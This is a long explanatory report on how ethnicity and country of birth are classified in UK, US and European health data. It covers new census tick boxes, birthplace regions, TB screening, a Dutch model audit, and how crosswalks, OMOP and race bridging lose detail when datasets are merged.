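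The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) wants a more radical review, in which statisticians would start from first principles, draw on the experiences of ethnic minorities, and not pursue harmonisation for its own sake. Failing that, it proposes seven broad groups, including "white other" and "not specified". In health data, a "white other" group would at least separate a Romanian farm worker's results from those of White British patients.

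### Choosing the new boxes

The Government Statistical Service asked the public which boxes to add in a consultation that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It received 1,433 responses, 1,320 from individuals and 113 from organisations. Only three of the organisations identified themselves as NHS boards or health bodies. The service received requests for more than 180 groups through these responses and its other discussions, compared with the 55 groups the ONS had assessed before the 2021 census.

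The Government Statistical Service's *Review of the ethnicity harmonised standard* (2026) explains how its team judges each request:

1. The team gives the group a score from 0 to 2 for how much equality monitoring and policy need the data, and another for how much services and the allocation of resources need them. The group must score at least 1 on either.
2. The team gives two more scores from 0 to 2. One is higher if write-in answers are a poor way to count the group, and the other is higher if questions on religion, national identity or country of birth are a poor substitute. The group must score at least 1 on both.
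3. The team studies whether the box is clear and acceptable, both to the people it is for and to those who should not tick it. It then rates the box red, amber or green.

In October 2026 the service announced which requests had reached the third step, due that autumn. They were for Jewish, Kurdish, Latin American, Sikh, Somali and Ukrainian boxes, and for separate boxes for Gypsies and Irish Travellers. A green rating will not guarantee a place, because the service will still have to consider space on the form and the effect on existing statistics. It has no plans to remove any current box.

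When the Government Statistical Service reviewed write-in answers from 11 data sources, "European" and "Polish" came up most often, followed by "Romanian". None of the three reached the third step, and the absence of "Polish" is surprising. The scoring may explain this, because groups that people write in often and consistently score lower at the second step. Statisticians can already count Poles fairly well from their written answers, and many Poles also appear in country-of-birth data. All three groups could still get a tick box, because the service will consider the write-in evidence again before finalising the list.

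### Should there be more boxes?

The best argument for adding tick boxes is that most organisations cannot use write-in answers. In a Government Statistical Service survey of people who collect and process official data, 45% said they could not offer a write-in box, and only 24% said their organisation could process or analyse the answers. Organisations also often leave write-in answers out of health records to save money. A patient who writes "Kurdish" may therefore be recorded as "any other ethnic group", and nobody can check whether Kurdish patients wait longer for treatment.

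The arguments for a Jewish option come from equality law and medicine. In *Lord Mann review of antisemitism and other forms of racism*, an official review of the NHS published in June 2026, Mann points out that the law protects Jews as both a religious and an ethnic group, while NHS data treat being Jewish only as a religion. The Jerusalem Post's report on the review said that general practices record a new patient's ethnicity but not religion. Mann argued that this could affect screening for breast cancer and for Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal inherited condition, and recommended that the health secretary consider adding both "Jewish" and "Sikh". The Board of Deputies, which represents British Jews, has long wanted the NHS to record Jewish ethnicity.

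Equality monitoring is a stronger argument for a "Jewish" tick box than genetics is. A hospital that wants to know whether Jewish patients receive worse care needs to know who identifies as Jewish, and a tick box measures that directly. The risk of an inherited disease, however, depends on descent. A convert may tick "Jewish" without having the extra risk, while a woman with Jewish grandparents may have it but tick only "British". The box would help doctors find people to invite for screening, but a question about grandparents would work better.

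Sikhs have a similar monitoring problem. A Sikh whose family came from Punjab will probably tick "Indian", and if the practice doesn't ask about religion, nobody can separate Sikh patients from Hindus or Muslims who ticked the same box. In its *Lord Mann Review* response, NHS England promises to consult on both additions, and the *Government response to the Lord Mann review* makes them subject to that consultation, which is due in early 2027.

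Relying on a religion question instead of changing the ethnicity list would miss people who consider themselves Jewish or Sikh by descent but answer "no religion". The Government Statistical Service already recommends asking about religion and national identity alongside ethnicity, but it has found that many surveys and administrative records leave out the national identity question. GP registration also leaves out religion.

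Adding new boxes to an ethnicity question also makes figures harder to compare over time. Suppose a general practice has 100 patients recorded as Indian, 30 of them Sikh. It adds a "Sikh" box to a question that allows one answer, asks everyone again, and 25 of the Sikh patients switch. The number recorded as Indian falls to 75, although nobody has left the practice. If the question allows several answers, the number stays at 100 only if all 25 tick both "Indian" and "Sikh".

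Longer lists take more time to read, and paper forms have limited space. The Government Statistical Service also worries that too many narrow categories could reduce the quality of the data or make them harder to analyse. If a hospital treats 12 Kurdish patients in a year, an auditor cannot learn much about a model's performance from them, and a published table showing that one of them has HIV might reveal who it is. Small numbers are a better reason to merge groups before publishing than to leave a category off the form, because the hospital cannot later identify Kurdish patients who were recorded only as "any other ethnic group".

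## What does country or continent of birth measure?

Country of birth seems more objective than ethnic group, because people cannot choose or change it. What it indicates about their health depends on how long they lived there and what happened to them. Statisticians also have to group about 200 countries into a few regions before most researchers can use the data, and they disagree about where several countries belong.

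### The birthplace questions

In the 2021 census of England and Wales, people ticked one of the four UK countries, the Republic of Ireland or "elsewhere" as their country of birth. Those who ticked "elsewhere" wrote in the country's current name. The American Community Survey works in much the same way. The U.S. Census Bureau's *For People Living in Group Quarters*, a guide for residents of places such as nursing homes, tells people to use today's borders. A woman born in Prague in 1970 should therefore write "Czech Republic", although she was born in Czechoslovakia and vaccinated by its health service. Some people write the old name anyway, and the ONS keeps a code for answers that say only "Czechoslovakia".

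The UK and the US define a migrant differently. The ONS uses place of birth, so a child born in Cyprus to British parents counts as non-UK-born. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Foreign-Born* defines "foreign born" as anyone who was not a US citizen at birth. A girl born in Cyprus to American parents therefore counts as native-born, even if she lives in Cyprus until she is 30. The British definition is more useful for studying childhood infections, since citizenship does not affect which bacteria a child is exposed to.

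### Where one region ends and another begins

The ONS publishes nine classifications of country of birth. The longest has 279 categories and the shortest has two, born in the UK and born outside it. The UN Statistics Division's *Standard Country or Area Codes for Statistical Use* groups countries into regions for the UN's own publications and says the grouping is for "statistical convenience". The U.S. Census Bureau's *The Foreign Born From Asia* uses similar regions but merges Central and Southern Asia.

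| Country of birth | ONS | U.S. Census Bureau | UN Statistics Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Europe | Western Asia | Western Asia |
| Cyprus | Europe | Western Asia | Western Asia |
| Russia | Europe | Eastern Europe | Eastern Europe |
| Iraq | Middle East | Western Asia | Western Asia |
| Iran | Middle East | South Central Asia | Southern Asia |
| Egypt | North Africa | Northern Africa | Northern Africa |
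| Mexico | Central America | Central America | Central America |

A British study that compares patients born in Europe with patients born in Asia will probably count people born in Turkey as European, and an American one will count them as Asian. If the two studies disagree, this difference may be part of the reason. All three lists put the whole of Russia in Europe, including Vladivostok, which is much closer to Tokyo than to Moscow.

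Only the ONS has a Middle East region, and its shorter lists merge it into "Middle East and Asia", which groups patients born in Lebanon with those born in Japan. Pew Research Center's *Statistical Portrait of the Foreign-Born Population in the United States, 2018* (2020) regroups American survey data with a combined "Middle East-North Africa" region, which takes Egypt out of Africa. North Africans make up one in six of the African-born population of the United States, according to a Census Bureau table reproduced by ProximityOne, a data company.

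All three lists put Mexico in Central America, but their broader categories group it with different countries. The U.S. Census Bureau puts it with Jamaica in Latin America and the Caribbean. A 22-category ONS list puts Jamaica with Canada in "North America and the Caribbean", and Mexico with Argentina in "Central and South America". Pew Research Center gives Mexico its own category, which makes sense for American data. According to the Census Bureau's *The Foreign-Born Population in the United States*, 55% of immigrants from Latin America in 2010 were born in Mexico, so an average for "Latin America" is largely an average for people born there.

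Region of birth is also easy to confuse with race. The Census Bureau warns that its figures on people born in Asia do not describe people who report their race as Asian. For instance, the Bureau counts immigrants born in Israel as born in Asia, but OMB gives "Israeli" as an example of its Middle Eastern or North African category.

### What a birthplace captures and what it misses

Birthplace is most useful when the cause of an illness lies early in life. It gives a doctor some idea of which infections a patient was exposed to as a child and which vaccines she is likely to have had. It may also suggest her preferred language. If she now lives somewhere else, it shows that she has migrated, which can interrupt treatment and separate her from her medical records. *Artificial Intelligence in migrant health* (Matlin, Claron and colleagues, 2025) notes that hunger, abuse and injury on the journey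 can also affect migrants' health.

Birthplace is a weaker guide to whether a patient can get care. Matlin and colleagues explain that recognised refugees have better access to healthcare, while undocumented migrants usually have no right to state services except in emergencies. A refugee and an undocumented migrant who were both born in Damascus can therefore have very different entitlements. The Census Bureau does not ask about legal status in its surveys. People who fear the authorities may also leave the birthplace question blank. The UK Data Service's *Country of birth in the 2021/22 Census* suggests that the British government's "hostile environment" policy made some migrants unwilling to answer it. If so, birthplace is most often missing for some of the people with the worst access to care.

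Three invented patients at a general practice in Leicester illustrate what country of birth can miss. The first was born in Nairobi to a family from Gujarat, moved to England when she was two and is now 60. The second is a Kenyan nurse who arrived last year at the age of 40. The third is the nurse's daughter, who was born in Leicester while her mother was studying there. A model that uses country of birth treats the first two women alike, although one spent two years in Kenya and the other nearly 40, and their ancestors came from different continents. It groups the daughter with patients whose families have always lived in Leicestershire, although she may have inherited conditions that run in her mother's family. A receptionist who is rude to Black patients will probably be rude to both the nurse and her daughter, although they were born in different countries.

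Extra questions can fill some of these gaps. The Census Bureau collects the year immigrants entered the country, and in the annual supplement to the Current Population Survey it also asks where each person's parents were born, so it can separate immigrants from their children, whom it calls the second generation. Researchers can't do this with health records that contain only the patient's own birthplace.

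### The healthy migrant effect

Migrants are often healthier than people born in the country they move to, at least when they first arrive, and in many countries they have lower death rates despite lower incomes. Researchers call this the healthy migrant effect. The main explanation is selection, since someone with severe heart disease is less likely to take a job abroad or pass a medical examination for a visa. The effect should be weaker among refugees, who had less choice about leaving.

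Some of migrants' apparent health advantage comes from errors in the data. Migrants who fall seriously ill sometimes go home to their families, and the country they leave does not record their deaths. A man who moves back to Poland without telling his general practice in Hull may stay on its list for years, where he appears to be a patient who never needs treatment.

The real part of the advantage tends to fade as migrants spend longer in the new country. Hard jobs and poor housing can wear down their health, and migrants may also take up local eating and smoking habits.

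A model that uses country of birth but not date of arrival can misestimate people's risk. Suppose a hospital's records cover 1,000 people aged 50, all born in the same country. Half arrived within the past five years, and 20 of them (4%) need an emergency admission during the year. The other half arrived more than 20 years ago, and 50 of them (10%) need one. A model given only their age and country of birth will predict a risk of 7% for everyone. An audit of calibration by country of birth will find no error, because 70 of the 1,000 people did need an emergency admission. But the model overestimates the risk for recent arrivals and underestimates it for those who arrived more than 20 years ago.

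### Would the continent do as well as the country?

Tuberculosis (TB) is the clearest case for using country of birth. The bacteria can lie dormant for years, so a person who breathed them in as a child in one country may fall ill as an adult in another. The UK Health Security Agency's *National quarterly report of tuberculosis in England* (2026) shows that 81.6% of people with TB in England in 2025 were born outside the UK. People born abroad made up 16.8% of residents in England and Wales in 2021, according to the Office for National Statistics' *The changing picture of long-term international migration, England and Wales*. The dates and areas do not quite match, but the figures imply that people born abroad are roughly 20 times as likely to fall ill with TB as people born in the UK.

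The UK screens long-term visa applicants for active TB, and the UKHSA also uses data from an NHS programme that tests for dormant infections.

Continent of birth is a poor guide to who needs a tuberculosis test. Healthcare Management's *Tuberculosis levels rise 11% in England in 2023* reports that rates that year were highest among people from India, Pakistan, Nigeria and Romania. A clinic that tested everyone born in Asia or Africa would miss people born in Romania, and if it added Europe, it would also have to test people born in Sweden. Rates differ even within western Europe. According to UKHSA figures, Portugal had 16 cases per 100,000 people in 2023 and Sweden had 4.

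The spread within Asia is wider. According to UKHSA's *Tuberculosis incidence and epidemiology, England, 2024*, China and the Philippines each accounted for about 7% of the TB cases reported worldwide in 2023. China has about 12 times as many people, so the rate of reported cases in the Philippines is about 12 times as high. The number of reported cases depends partly on how thoroughly a country looks for them, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

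An invented example shows what this does to screening. A clinic has 1,000 new patients who were born in Asia, 800 of them in a country with 10 cases per 100,000 people and 200 in a country with 600. The average is 128. The clinic tests people from places with a rate above 40:

| Rule | Patients tested | Share of expected cases among those tested |
|---|---|---|
| Rate for the continent | 1,000 | 100% |
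| Rate for the country | 200 | 94% |

With the country rule, the clinic finds nearly all the cases using a fifth of the tests. If it raises its threshold to 150, it tests nobody under the continent rule but still tests the same 200 people under the country rule.

A country's rate is an average across regions that can differ widely. In 2024, London had 20.6 cases per 100,000 people and South West England had 4.2, a wider gap than between Portugal and Sweden. Rates also change over time, so a birth country's current rate may be the wrong one for someone who emigrated decades ago. England's rate fell from 15.6 in 2011 to about 8 in 2023.

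For a model of TB risk, the best inputs are probably the TB rate in the patient's country of birth while they lived there and the years since arrival, rather than the country's name. Using the rate also helps with small groups. If only three patients in the data were born in Moldova, a model can't learn anything reliable from the label "Moldova", but it can use Moldova's rate in the same way as any other country's.

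Country of birth also helps predict who has hepatitis B, a virus that damages the liver. Babies who catch it from their mothers usually carry it for life, often without symptoms, so a person's risk depends more on where they were born than on where they live now. American guidance has long recommended testing people born in countries where the virus is common. It also recommends testing some unvaccinated people born in the United States whose parents came from the worst-affected regions. To identify this second group, a model would need the parents' birthplaces rather than the patient's.

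Treating a continent as one place is also risky in an audit. Asiedu, Dieng and colleagues (2023), in *Globalizing Fairness Attributes in Machine Learning*, propose that developers check health models in Africa by country of origin, among other attributes. They count 24 low-income countries, one high-income country and more than 2,000 languages on the continent, and warn that a model that works in one country may not work in another. The paper does not test a model, but the differences it describes could plausibly affect one. For instance, countries with few scanners or laboratories produce different records from those with many.

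### Why European researchers use birthplace

Many European researchers use birthplace because they have no ethnicity data. As Wójcik explains in *Ethnicity in Clinical Algorithms* (2023), the vast majority of EU member states do not systematically collect data on race. She draws on the legal scholar Möschel for the reasons:

- Many Europeans fear that official racial categories would keep alive the belief in biological races.
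- A Marxist and socialist tradition regards class and gender as better ways to study disadvantage.
- The Holocaust made the act of classifying people by race unconscionable to many.
- Governments could misuse the data, even if they collected it with good intentions.

European data protection law, which treats ethnic origin as sensitive, adds a further obstacle.

Population registers in the Nordic countries record where each resident was born, and researchers can link this to hospital records through personal identity numbers. They can therefore study migrants across a whole population without sending out questionnaires.

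Birthplace cannot show discrimination against minorities born in the country. Wójcik describes the forced sterilisation of Roma women and their segregation in maternity wards as one of the most graphic examples of discrimination in European healthcare. Country-of-birth data cannot distinguish a Roma woman born in Slovakia from anyone else born there. An audit by birthplace could therefore find that a model works equally well for migrants and natives but miss that it fails Roma patients.

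The Netherlands partly addresses this by looking back one generation. In the data Statistics Netherlands held for 2016, the "migration background" of people born abroad was their own country of birth. For people born in the Netherlands, it was their non-Dutch parent's country of birth, or their mother's if both parents were non-Dutch. A woman born in Rotterdam to a Turkish mother and a Moroccan father therefore had a Turkish background, but if she had a son with a Dutch-born man, he would count as Dutch.

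Statistics Netherlands then divided these backgrounds into Western and non-Western. This division was also debatable, because it classed Turkey as non-Western but Japan and Indonesia as Western. The agency has since replaced it with a classification based on continents and a few common countries of origin.

### A Dutch audit by migration background

Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, used the 2016 records of 112,872 patients at Dutch general practices to build models predicting who would go into hospital in 2017. About 10% did. The inputs were age, sex, household prosperity, and either diagnoses or prescriptions. The researchers used migration background to audit the models, comparing errors between patients with a Dutch background (84%) and a non-Western one (16%). They excluded people with a Western migration background, so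 the study cannot show how the models perform for Polish workers, for example.

The models missed slightly more of the hospital admissions among non-Western patients:

| | Dutch | Non-Western |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the test | 23,566 | 4,652 |
| Admissions missed, using diagnoses | 33.3% | 34.9% |
| Admissions missed, using prescriptions | 38.4% | 40.2% |
| Admissions missed, using diagnoses and a more flexible method | 80.8% | 83.7% |
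| All predictions correct, using diagnoses | 67.8% | 70.6% |

These gaps are too small to prove much. If non-Western patients in the test went into hospital at the same rate as in the full dataset, about 420 of them did, and a difference of 1.6 percentage points amounts to about seven people, which chance could easily produce. The gap is in the same direction for all three models, but they were tested on the same patients, so this adds little evidence. The first model was right more often overall for non-Western patients, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that it favoured them. None of the models predicted well, and fewer than one in five of the patients the first model flagged went into hospital.

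Non-Western patients had a slightly lower raw hospital admission rate, 9.1% against 9.8%, but this is weak evidence of a healthy migrant effect. They were almost four years younger on average, and many may have been born in the Netherlands.

Migration background was closely related to prosperity. In the non-Western group, 28.5% of patients were in the least prosperous category, compared with 8.0% of the Dutch group. Parsons and colleagues estimated that prosperity accounted for the small link between migration background and hospital admission. They also found that a little unmeasured confounding (some other cause linked to both prosperity and admission) would be enough to eliminate this result.

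A cancer diagnosis was less common among non-Western patients (2.6% against 5.6%), but when the researchers fitted a separate model to each group, it raised their predicted risk of admission more. The researchers suggest that migrants may take part in screening less often and so be diagnosed at a later stage. But they also cite other research in which the children of non-Western migrants knew as much about cervical screening as people without a migrant background, after adjustment for other differences. The Dutch classification puts these children in the same group as their parents. If late diagnosis mainly affects the parents, an audit of the combined group will understate the problem for them and suggest that their children share it, which may not be true.

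## What is lost when different classifications are merged?

A single hospital seldom has enough records to train a health model, particularly for small ethnic groups, so researchers pool data from many hospitals and sometimes from several countries. The hospitals' forms rarely offer the same categories. Harmonisation makes the data comparable by mapping all the categories to one list. A crosswalk is a table that shows how the categories in one list map to those in another. Most crosswalks lose detail, and some can't be built without guessing.

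### Building a crosswalk

The National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a US research database, shows how much work this takes. When Cook (2022), in *Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity*, examined it in the summer of 2021, it held records on 6.5 million patients from 56 health care institutions. Researchers who merge data like these have to take five steps:

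1. List every code in the source data. N3C's institutions had recorded "White" in 21 different ways, "Asian" in 22 and "Black or African American" in 24. They had also marked missing answers in 29 ways, most often with a zero.
2. Choose a target list. N3C uses the five races of the 1997 US standard, with a separate field for Hispanic origin. A longer list keeps more detail, but if one hospital recorded only "Asian", nobody can sort its patients into Koreans and Filipinos.
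3. Build the crosswalk, with a row for every source code. N3C's crosswalk had gaps. For example, 18,885 patients stayed under "Black" instead of moving to "Black or African American", so a researcher who selected only the official category would have missed them.
4. Decide what to do with multiple answers, residual categories and blanks.
5. Write down each decision and keep the original codes. Cook could find N3C's mapping errors only because the database had kept what the hospitals sent.

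Answers that name more than one race are hard to handle because hospitals record them differently. N3C's sources used 119 codes for multiracial patients, but only 3.8% of these patients had their specific races recorded. The rest had a general label such as "two or more races". After a crosswalk converts "White and Black" to "multiracial", the specific races can't be recovered from the new label.

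Residual categories contain whoever did not fit the original list, so two with the same name can hold different groups of people. In N3C, 61% of the patients under "Other" were Hispanic, partly because hospitals using one common data format are supposed to put "Hispanic" there if staff have entered it as a race. N3C had also moved all American Indian and Alaska Native patients into "Other" until the government could consult tribal leaders about using their data. A finding about "Other" patients in this database would therefore have described two groups with little in common. OMB tells federal agencies that merge small groups to name every category in the label, rather than use "other".

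After this work, 20.7% of N3C's patients still had no standard race. More than half of those patients had no race recorded, which no crosswalk can fix. Among Hispanic patients, 51.7% had no standard race, so a researcher who dropped records without one would have lost more than half of this group. Mapping errors affected only 0.6% of patients, but 45.6% of those affected were Black, compared with less than 15% of the whole database.

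### Losing detail and having to guess

A row in a crosswalk can work in one of three ways:

| Mapping | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | "Bangladeshi" (UK 2001) to "Bangladeshi" (UK 2021) | The category carries over |
| Many-to-one | "Indian", "Pakistani" and "Bangladeshi" to "Asian" | Detail disappears |
| One-to-many | "White" (US 1997) to "White" or "Middle Eastern or North African" (US 2024) | Someone has to guess |

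The direction of the mapping matters. A developer with records from before and after an American hospital changed its form can convert the new ones to the 1997 list by moving Middle Eastern patients back into "White". This is nearly accurate, but a few patients, such as some Sudanese people, would probably have ticked "Black" on the old form.

Converting the old records to the 2024 list is much harder. If the developer leaves everyone recorded as "White" in that category, the "Middle Eastern or North African" column will contain only recent patients. Suppose the hospital also started using a better heart drug in the year it changed its form. The model could then learn that Middle Eastern patients are less likely to die from a heart attack, only because those recorded as such were treated later.

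Categories with the same name do not always cover the same people either. "Any other White background" on the UK's 2001 list includes Roma patients, who have their own box on the 2021 list. Venkataramani, Manski and Mullahy (2025) point out in *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* that a label can also mean different things in two places that use the same list. For instance, one hospital may ask patients to choose their category, while another lets a receptionist choose.

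### Three patients in five classifications

Three invented patients show how far the lists diverge. The table gives the answers that the definitions suggest, though patients can choose others.

| Classification | Woman born in Nairobi to Gujarati parents | Man born in Cairo | Woman of Chinese descent born in Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 1997 | Asian; not Hispanic | White; not Hispanic | Asian; Hispanic |
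| US 2024 | Asian (Asian Indian) | Middle Eastern or North African (Egyptian) | Asian (Chinese), Hispanic or Latino (Peruvian), or both |
| UK 2001 | Indian, under "Asian" | Any other ethnic group, under "Other" | Chinese, under "Other" |
| UK 2021 | Indian, under "Asian" | Arab, under "Other" | Chinese, under "Asian" |
| Continent of birth | Africa | Africa | South America |

The woman from Nairobi is the easiest to classify by ethnicity, because all four lists classify her by her family's origins in India. Only her continent of birth puts her in a different category, Africa.

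The man from Cairo changes category most often. He was classified as White in America until 2024. In England, the 2001 census had no specific category for him, so he might have ticked "Any other ethnic group", "Any other White background" or even "African". The 2021 census offers "Arab", but a Coptic Christian from Cairo may not consider himself Arab.

The woman from Lima fits two American categories. On the 1997 form she could say that she was Hispanic and then tick "Asian", while the 2024 form lets her tick both boxes or only one. Neither British list has a place for her South American background.

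Each pair of patients shares a broad group under at least one classification. By continent of birth, the man from Cairo and the woman from Nairobi are both African. The man from Cairo and the woman from Lima are both "Other" on the UK's 2001 list, and the two women are both "Asian" on the 2021 list. A British study that switched to the newer list could therefore move the woman from Lima from "Other" to "Asian".

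No crosswalk can reconcile these differences using the broad labels alone. If an American hospital recorded the man from Cairo as "White" in 2015, that label does not show that he would tick "Arab" in England. A researcher who has only the continent of birth and assumes that patients born in Africa are Black will be wrong about both the man from Cairo and the woman from Nairobi.

### What "Asian" means in Britain and America

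"Asian" is probably the most misleading label when British and American data are merged. In NHS data it mostly means South Asian, since Chinese patients are under "Other". The American category also includes East and Southeast Asians and, since 2024, Central Asians such as Uzbeks, whom the 1997 definition did not mention.

This matters because health differs within the group. Venkataramani and colleagues used a national American survey of 25,500 Asian adults from 1999 to 2018 to compare diagnosed diabetes, adjusted for age and sex:

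| Group | Share of Asian adults | Diagnosed with diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 23% | 6.4% |
| Filipino | 20% | 10.0% |
| Asian Indian | 22% | 11.2% |
| Other Asian | 36% | 8.4% |
| All Asian adults | 100% | 9.0% |

Suppose an American model gives every Asian patient the average diabetes risk of 9.0%, and a clinic in Leicester uses it for 1,000 Indian patients. The model will predict 90 cases. If Indians in Leicester have the same rate as Indians in America, there will be 112, so the model underestimates their risk by a fifth even though its data were correct.

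### What HL7 and OMOP keep

Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?*, note that American health care organisations face no widespread requirement to standardise how they record race, though common data formats provide some consistency. Health Level Seven (HL7), a standards body, publishes the format that hospitals most often use to exchange records. Cook explains that this format has five main race codes, such as 2028-9 for "Asian", and almost 900 more detailed codes beneath them. Ethnicity is a separate field, with 41 detailed groups under "Hispanic or Latino". A hospital that has collected detailed data can therefore send much of that detail in this format.

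Researchers often convert these records to another format, the OMOP Common Data Model, which lets them run the same analysis on data from many hospitals. OMOP gives each patient one row, with one space for race and one for ethnicity. Its list of races has also been much shorter. On the forum of OHDSI, the network behind OMOP, a user named Piper asked why many of the detailed race codes were missing and was told that OMOP included only the top two levels of codes.

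A patient's row has space for only one race. For patients with several, HL7's guide to converting records, *FHIR to OMOP FHIR IG*, puts a code for "more than one race" in the row and stores each race separately in another table. Researchers lose no information if they know to look in that table. In *Multiple race solution?*, forum users including MPhilofsky discussed older advice to put only the most recently recorded race in the patient's row. Under that rule, the race listed for a woman who is Black and White could change because she filled in a new form.

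The new American question fits OMOP badly. In a forum thread called *Race and Ethnicity in the OMOP CDM*, a user asked whether "Hispanic or Latino" would become a race option now that OMB had combined the two questions. The reply was that race and ethnicity would remain separate fields for the time being. Anyone who ticks only "Hispanic or Latino" therefore has no race to record. In All of Us, a large American research programme, the race column for these participants contains "No matching concept", according to the programme's guide *Race and Ethnicity Data Collection and Transformation*.

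Privacy rules in the same programme can also remove detail. In its more widely available dataset, the man from Cairo would appear under "Another single population", together with Native Hawaiians and American Indians. Researchers need access to a more restricted dataset to see the answer he gave. All of Us plans to drop the separate race and ethnicity columns, and advises researchers to use a single combined column where possible.

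In Britain, OMOP's field names are confusing. UCLH, a London hospital trust, puts a patient's NHS ethnic category in a race field. It leaves the ethnicity field empty because that field only distinguishes Hispanic from non-Hispanic patients, which the trust considers useless in the UK. An American developer who looks under "ethnicity" may wrongly conclude that the hospital never asked patients for it. HERON-UK, which publishes advice on converting British records, recommends keeping the NHS code alongside the standard OMOP race code, and a mapping between the two has been available since August 2025. If a patient's records contain different categories, researchers choose one for the main table, such as the most common, and keep the rest elsewhere.

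### Bridging from several races to one

When one category corresponds to several others, statisticians sometimes estimate what share of people belongs in each. The best-known example is race bridging in the United States. In the 2000 census people could choose several races, but most states' death certificates still allowed only one, so the racial categories for deaths no longer matched those for the population when calculating death rates. According to the National Center for Health Statistics' *Documentation for Vintage 2020 Bridged-Race Postcensal Population Estimates for Calculating Vital Rates*, states began to change their certificates and other vital records in 2003 and finished in 2018.

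An invented county shows why the rates go wrong. It has 1,000 residents who tick only "American Indian or Alaska Native" on the census and 1,000 who tick both that and "White". In each group, ten people die during the year. The certificates have room for one race, and relatives choose "American Indian or Alaska Native" for all ten people in the first group but for only two in the second. The county therefore records 12 American Indian deaths. The true rate is 10 per 1,000, but the apparent rate depends on whom the statistician counts in the population:

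| Population counted as American Indian or Alaska Native | People | Apparent deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only those who ticked nothing else | 1,000 | 12 |
| Everyone who ticked it | 2,000 | 6 |
| Those who ticked nothing else, plus half of the rest | 1,500 | 8 |
| Those who ticked nothing else, plus a fifth of the rest | 1,200 | 10 |

Only the last row is right, because it divides the population in the same way as the relatives divided the deaths.

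*Bridging Between Two Standards for Collecting Information on Race and Ethnicity* (Parker, Schenker and colleagues, 2004) measured these shares with the National Health Interview Survey, which lets people report several races and then asks which one best represents them. Between 1997 and 2000, 4,898 people reported more than one race. Among those who reported American Indian or Alaska Native and White, 21% chose American Indian or Alaska Native as their main race, 74% chose White, and the rest named no main race.

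The researchers then built statistical models to predict the choice from a person's age, sex, Hispanic origin and region, and from the racial make-up and urbanisation of their county. The share of people who were both Black and White that the models assigned to "White" ranged from almost none in some states to more than half in others. The Census Bureau used these predictions to convert its 31 combinations of races into the four races of the 1977 standard.

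For most groups, the method hardly affected national death rates. Parker and colleagues compared it with splitting each multiracial group equally between its races:

| Deaths per 100,000 in 2000, adjusted for age | Bridging with the models | Equal split |
|---|---|---|
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 697.9 | 569.3 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 505.5 | 504.3 |
| Black | 1,121.7 | 1,126.1 |
| White | 849.9 | 850.7 |

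With an equal split, the American Indian death rate looks 18% lower. Many people in this group also report another race, and few of them choose American Indian as their main one, so an equal split adds too many people to the group's population. Even the bridged rate is uncertain, because death certificates often record American Indians as another race.

Bridging has other weaknesses. Almost one in five of the multiracial people in the survey did not choose one of the four races as their main one, and the models left them out. The method also assumes that people's answers to an interviewer resemble what a relative or funeral director would put on a death certificate. The estimates continued until 2020 but, according to the National Center for Health Statistics' documentation, always used the shares from 1997 to 2000, so by the end they relied on answers at least 20 years old. The center's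 *U.S. Census Populations With Bridged Race Categories* announced that the series was ending because official birth and death rates now follow the 1997 standard.

Bridging is also of limited use for building a health model, because it estimates group sizes rather than the race a particular person would choose. Nationally, the models assigned 63% of people who were both Black and White to "Black" and 37% to "White". If a developer labelled such patients at random in these proportions, the totals would be correct, but only about 53% of the patients would get the label they would have chosen. Labelling them all "Black" would be correct for 63% of them but would make the Black group too large.

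### When the model and the clinic use different labels

The same problem arises when a clinic wants to use published research. Suppose a model gives the risk of diabetes for each category on form A, but the clinic records its patients' categories on form B. Venkataramani and colleagues call this differential covariate classification. It can happen even when everyone answers truthfully, because the same woman may answer "White" on one form and "Hispanic or Latino" on another.

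The risk that the clinic wants is linked to the two forms by this formula:

P(diabetes | B) = sum over all categories of A of [ P(diabetes | A and B) × P(A | B) ]

P(A | B) is the share of the clinic's group who would fall into each category on form A. A survey that asks people both questions can measure this. P(diabetes | A and B) is the diabetes risk for people with a particular pair of labels. The model gives only P(diabetes | A), the average risk across everyone in that form A category, whatever they would answer on form B.

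If every category on form B is simply a combination of categories on form A, the problem disappears. A clinic that records "Asian" can calculate its risk exactly from a model with separate risks for Chinese, Filipino, Indian and other Asian patients, by taking a weighted average. In the other direction, it can only set limits. Let r be the risk in a category on form A, and q the share of people in that category who also have the clinic's label. The risk for people with both labels must then lie between these two values:

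- at least (r − (1 − q)) / q, or zero if this is negative, which would be the case if as many of the diabetics as possible had a different label on form B;
- at most r / q, or 100% if this is higher, which would be the case if as many of them as possible had the clinic's label.

For example, in the American survey, 9.0% of Asian adults had diabetes and about 23% of all Asian adults were Chinese. From these two figures alone, the diabetes rate among Chinese adults could be anything from zero to 39%. The actual rate was 6.4%.

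Venkataramani and colleagues also tested the change in the US standard. In October 2025 they asked 955 members of a YouGov survey panel the new combined question. The same people had answered the old pair of questions at least three months earlier, and about 12% gave a different answer this time. The number of Hispanic respondents rose from 112 to 154, of whom 110 had been Hispanic on the old form and 44 had not.

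A hypothetical clinic that uses the new question wants to know how many of these 154 people have diabetes. From older research, it knows only that 16 of the 112 people who were Hispanic on the old form have it, or 14.3%. Two of the 112 are no longer in the group, and either or both could be among the 16, so between 14 and 16 of the 110 who stayed have diabetes. The clinic knows nothing about the 44 newcomers, so any number of them could have it. The total is therefore between 14 and 60 of the 154 people, or 9% to 39%.

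The survey had also asked about diabetes, so the researchers could check the true figure, which was 21 people, or 13.6%. A clinic that had ignored the change and used the old rate of 14.3% would have been off by only 0.7 percentage points. The wide limits are a worst case, and nobody seriously expects all 44 newcomers to be diabetic. They show how little can be concluded from the crosswalk alone, not how large the error usually is. The 12% is also an imperfect measure of the new wording's effect, because some people might have changed their answer between surveys even if the question had stayed the same.

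A clinic can narrow the limits by making assumptions. If it assumes that between 5% and 20% of the newcomers have diabetes, the range for the whole group shrinks to between 10.5% and 16.1%. But this range is reliable only if the assumption is sound, and Venkataramani and colleagues warn that even sensible assumptions may not be enough to tell whether diabetes is twice or half as common among Asian Indians as among Chinese people.

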